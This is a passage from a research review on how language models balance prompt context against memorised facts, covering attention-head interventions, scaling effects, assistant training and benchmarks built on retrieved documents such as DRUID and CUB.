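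JUICE did much better than PH3 in Gemma and after false passages. But the two methods were almost equal in LLaMA2-7B after a single false sentence, which is the type of conflict Jin and colleagues designed PH3 to handle. Li and colleagues say that PH3 transfers poorly from capitals to unrelated relations such as company headquarters. That holds for Gemma, but in LLaMA2-7B, PH3 raised accuracy on headquarters after a false sentence from 1.1% to 74.0%, while JUICE reached 74.3%.

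JUICE's success also weakens the case against fixed roles, because some heads apparently have a consistent effect across relations and types of conflict, even if others change. JUICE selected heads using only four examples about capitals, yet the same heads helped with questions about authors, athletes and companies, whether the context was a single sentence or a passage. This fits poorly with the view that each relation has its own set of heads, but the comparison is imperfect because JUICE targets contradictions, while Niu and colleagues studied context about another subject.

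### What would decide the dispute

The three main studies used different models, contexts and methods of finding heads, so they don't directly contradict one another. A decisive experiment would test the same facts in one model with four kinds of context (irrelevant sentences, related sentences, single contradictions and full passages) and repeat every search several times. If heads have fixed roles, each head should push in the same direction in every context. If their roles depend on the relation, searches on the same relation should agree more than searches on different ones. If their roles depend on the conflict, reversals like those in Gemma should reappear on new facts and in other models.

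The experiment should also record what each head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream. For example, a head might always copy the most prominent city name available to it. It would support the false answer when that name came from the prompt, and the memorised answer when earlier layers had made the real capital more prominent. Both sides would then be partly right, because the head would have a different effect in each case while performing the same operation. Measuring only the effect of removing the head can't distinguish this from a change in the operation itself.

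### No test of relevance

Even with a settled list of heads, someone would still have to decide which text the model should use. The mask from Kukreja and colleagues requires the start and end of the context to be specified, and it blocks the chosen heads from reading all of it, relevant or not. On PubMedQA, one added abstract that was meant to be irrelevant happened to raise Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant text and a sentence with the answer, masking the whole context made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Kukreja and colleagues also tried masking only the irrelevant part, but they had to mark that part in advance.

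PH3 and JUICE also let the user choose whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. With its context heads removed, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised capital 97.9% of the time and the one in the prompt 0.6%. Removing these heads protects the model from a false claim that Rome is the capital of France, but would probably also make it ignore a correct report that a country had moved its capital.

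## Larger models, assistant training and real documents

Most of the evidence so far comes from base models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters completing short sentences. Many people use larger models trained as assistants, often with retrieved documents in the prompt. Each of these differences could change how often answers are context-dominant.

### Model size

Cheng and colleagues repeated the four-way count on Llama-3 70B and Pythia 12B and found nearly the same breakdown as in the smaller models. In Llama-3 70B, 14.5% of prompts had mixed candidates with a context-based one ranked first, and 9.3% had only context-based candidates, so 23.8% were context-dominant, compared with 25.8% for the 8B model. The figures for Pythia 12B were 19.0% and 13.4%, or 32.4% in total, compared with 33.5% for Pythia 6.9B.

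Model size seems to matter more when the context contradicts the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and found a rank correlation of +0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. The correlation was lowest for official languages (+0.43) and capitals (+0.48), and between +0.77 and +0.81 for sports, authors, headquarters and founders. Larger models probably give more memorised answers partly because they have memorised more facts. Many of the smaller models had memorised no authors at all.

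Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that, after the Honda sentence, a small model says a French film is in English and a larger one correctly says it is in French. The share of memorised answers rises, but both answers can be query-dominant, in which case the context-dominant share stays the same. Cheng and colleagues also compared only two pairs of models, all with at least 6.9 billion parameters, and used contexts that don't contradict the fact.

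*Better and Worse with Scale* measures how much several kinds of context raise the logit of a word they contain, using the same seven Cerebras-GPT models for each, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows this rise for the smallest and largest models, and the correct answer's lead over that word with the context present. A negative lead means the context word is ahead.

| Context | Rise of context word: 111M | Rise of context word: 13B | Correct answer's lead: 111M | Correct answer's lead: 13B |
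|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | +9.69 | +2.30 | −5.53 | +1.03 |
| Related | +7.06 | +3.90 | −4.09 | +4.37 |
| Irrelevant | +3.02 | +4.61 | +3.33 | +5.96 |
| Random word | +0.82 | +1.97 | +5.54 | +8.24 |

The paper's examples of false statements contradict the queried fact ("The capital of Germany is Munich"). It fits a power law to the rise of the context word:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

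where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $b$ is −0.33 for false statements, −0.14 for related context, +0.09 for irrelevant context and +0.22 for random words. Making a model ten times larger would thus cut the effect of a false statement by about half and increase that of an irrelevant sentence by about a quarter. The exponents have the same signs in six Pythia models.

The paper concludes that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant words, but this doesn't mean they answer with those words more often. Without context, the correct answer's lead over the word from the irrelevant sentence grew from 6.30 logits in the smallest model to 10.40 in the largest. Adding the irrelevant sentence reduced this lead by more in the largest model (4.44 logits against 2.97), but the remaining lead was still larger than in the smallest. Something similar could explain why Llama-3 70B gives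 about as many context-dominant answers as the 8B model, although the study tracked only words that appear in the context, not associations like "Japanese".

The power laws also extrapolate poorly to much larger models. In the three largest Cerebras models, the rise under irrelevant context was 4.67, 4.50 and 4.61, so it had stopped growing by 2.7 billion parameters. The effect of false statements had also mostly levelled off by that size.

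Liu and Chu measured whole sentences in 20 models from four newer families. The tendency to repeat an opinion from the prompt weakened with size, from 3.91 to 3.35 (in average log-probability per token) between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The tendency to repeat true statements about another subject also weakened, but the tendency to repeat false statements about the queried subject grew slightly. This increase seems to contradict the result for Cerebras-GPT, but a higher score for the whole sentence needn't mean a higher score for the false answer, because "Tokyo is part of France" shares most of its words with the correct reply, "Tokyo is part of Japan".

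Liu and Chu also found that larger models gave a larger boost to opinions that were not in the prompt. For a supportive opinion on the question asked, the gain rose from 0.06 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.27 in the largest. They suggest that small models mostly repeat words, while larger ones pick up more of the context's topic and style. If this also applied to facts, larger models might produce more answers like "Japanese", which the context suggests but doesn't contain. The counts for Llama-3 70B show no overall increase in context-dominant answers, but they don't separate copied answers from derived ones.

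### Training as an assistant

Companies usually train a base model further to follow instructions or to reason before answering. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base versions on prompts that contained a false statement. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of memorised answers.

| Relation | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
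|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Further training therefore has no consistent effect on reliance on memory. Even within a family, whether training increased or decreased that reliance sometimes depended on the model's size. The wording of the prompt may also matter, because these figures come from the question-and-answer format that kept Qwen3-14B from giving memorised capitals. Training may have taught Qwen3 to treat that format as reading comprehension without making it rely less on memory in general.

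The assistant models that Liu and Chu tested all resisted false statements better than their base versions. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case, because both versions began with almost the same accuracy. A false statement lowered the base model's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4% and the assistant's from 79.2% to 55.3%. For Mistral-7B, the base model lost 29.3 points and the assistant 16.2, and for Gemma-2-9B the losses were 27.8 and 11.8. Some of this advantage may arise because assistants are more likely than base models to answer a question rather than continue the text in some other way. The advantage also didn't hold for every kind of context. When Liu and Chu put Gemma's own earlier reply before the question, the assistant's accuracy fell by 27.6 points, while the base model's barely changed.

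These results mostly concern contradicting context. Measurements by Niu and colleagues give a hint about irrelevant context. It raised the context word's logit almost as much in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B as in the base version, but it lowered the correct answer's logit only in the base version. Cheng and colleagues used only base models, so their counts don't show whether an assistant would give fewer context-dominant answers.

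### Retrieved documents

Most of these experiments used texts written for the purpose. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) compared such texts with passages from the web. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched Google and Bing for evidence, and used a ranking model to choose the most relevant paragraphs. They also included the fact-checkers' own summaries. Crowd workers judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

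About half of the passages had no clear stance on the claim or too little information to settle it. Very few were unrelated to it, as one would expect from a search engine. A search for the original language of A Secret would probably return pages about the film, not about Honda. Real systems may therefore retrieve inconclusive or loosely related text more often than the kind of sentence Cheng and colleagues tested.

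Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID. Llama-3.1 8B's verdict from memory disagreed with 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, which Xie and colleagues built from model-written passages. The comparison is rough because it mixes supporting and refuting evidence. The paper also describes conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which is hard to reconcile with the 58.1% figure.

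To measure how much a model uses a passage, Hagström and colleagues asked it to call each claim true, false or undecided ("None"), with and without the evidence. For each verdict $t$, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C+Q) - P(t \mid Q)}{1 - P(t \mid Q)} & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C+Q) - P(t \mid Q)}{P(t \mid Q)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

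Here $Q$ is the claim and $C$ is the evidence. The final score averages the three values, after reversing the sign for verdicts the evidence doesn't support, and runs from −1 to 1. In an invented example, refuting evidence raises the probability of "false" from 30% to 65%, and lowers "true" from 50% to 20% and "None" from 20% to 15%. The three values are 0.5, −0.6 and −0.25, so the score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.45.

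On the artificial datasets, Llama-3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence. Refuting evidence often made them less likely to judge a claim false. This rarely happened with DRUID, where the models also used supporting evidence less. No single property of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted its influence well. Refuting passages from fact-checking sites had more effect than other refuting passages, perhaps because they address the claim directly and assertively.

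Hagström and colleagues conclude that findings about models' inner workings may not generalise if they are based on artificial text. The task format is probably not the main problem, since the mechanism didn't change when they turned CounterFact's sentences into claims. But DRUID can't test class-based (mis)generalisation directly, because a model that must choose between "true", "false" and "None" can't answer "Japanese".

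### Methods that steer the use of context

Hagström and colleagues then included DRUID in CUB, their benchmark of seven methods for controlling how models use context. They applied these to up to nine models, from GPT-2 XL to Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters:

- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples with true, false, irrelevant and missing context.
- Prompting selects the best of 12 instructions for each model and dataset.
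- The multi-agent method has the model judge whether the context is relevant, then check whether its own answer is faithful to it.
- PH3 removes attention heads, either to favour the context or to favour memory, and counts as two methods.
- COIECD and ACD combine the model's predictions with and without the context. COIECD aims to make the model follow conflicting context, and ACD aims to make it ignore irrelevant context.

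Besides DRUID, the benchmark contains simple facts from CounterFact and questions from Natural Questions, which come with Wikipedia passages. In CounterFact, the irrelevant context is a random fact, like the Honda sentence. In Natural Questions, it is a different paragraph from the same Wikipedia page as the answer, which makes it harder to recognize as irrelevant. A model scores a point for giving the answer that a relevant passage supports, even if that answer is false. With irrelevant context, it scores a point for keeping its original answer, right or wrong.

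No method worked well for every kind of context. The version of PH3 that favours context helped models follow conflicting passages but made them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, and ACD did the opposite. On Natural Questions and DRUID, the average gain across all contexts was close to zero for every method. The multi-agent method clearly helped with irrelevant passages but did little for relevant ones.

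With prompting, fine-tuning or the context version of PH3, every model reached a perfect score on CounterFact's false statements, but scores on the other two datasets did not improve as much. PH3's success on sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome" is therefore weak evidence that removing heads would work on ordinary documents.

Larger models generally did better on Natural Questions and DRUID. On CounterFact, scores tended to fall with size, which the researchers attribute to its artificial text confusing larger models. Another possible reason is that models lose a point for keeping to the memorised answer after a false statement, which larger models did more often in the 31-model replication.

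When a model was more confident in its answer without context, it also tended to keep that answer after irrelevant context, both in CounterFact and in Natural Questions (a correlation of about 0.36). The earlier finding that weak guesses change most easily therefore extends to tests with passages from real documents. Assistant training correlated with better scores on DRUID's irrelevant passages, but there are only about 17 of these among 4,302 test cases (0.4%).

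### Tasks that need the passage and tasks that don't

CUB rewards following relevant context, but a user may sometimes want the model to answer from memory. *Task Matters* varies whether the model should rely on the context while keeping the facts the same. The researchers first asked each model about a fact in several wordings and kept only the facts on which its answer was consistent. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If the model answered that flying boulders had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

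The six models were five open assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In four tasks, they had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or give both answers. In a fifth task, they received two conflicting passages without being told which source to prefer.

Contradictions between the passage and a model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy. When the task was to answer from the passage, every model did worse if the two conflicted. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Yet when told to answer from memory, it often followed the plausible false passage instead, so it had no consistent bias toward either source.

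Repetition also shifted the answers. In the task with two conflicting passages, the models gave only the answer that contradicted their memory in 23.1% of their errors. This share rose to 48.1% when the contradicting passage appeared several times. Repeating a false sentence had a similar effect on the Pythia models.

These results can't reliably rank the models, because each model had its own set of questions. An earlier draft of *Task Matters* lists 6,217 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 177 for OLMo. The study used multiple-choice questions because GPT-4o, when it graded free-text answers to 50 questions, agreed with human graders less than they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). In one case, it rejected a reply that correctly repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on a sore tooth. A grading model's own knowledge can therefore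 distort measurements of how faithfully another model uses its context.

### What is known about newer models

Researchers have tested several recent commercial models, including GPT-5.2, with misleading or useless text. Jeripity Venkata gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others a single false sentence, and Zhang and colleagues put thousands of invented words before questions to GPT-5.5. The Honda prompt is unlike both because it uses a true statement about something else to suggest a rival answer.

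None of these three studies reports the split between context-dominant and query-dominant answers. Computing it requires a ranked list of next tokens with and without the context, but in *Task Matters* GPT-5.2 wrote an explanation before choosing its answer, so the first token it produced was not the answer. The finding that a quarter to a third of prompts were context-dominant therefore can't be applied to these models. A comparable test could ask each question many times, with and without an unrelated sentence, and count the answers that appear only with that sentence.
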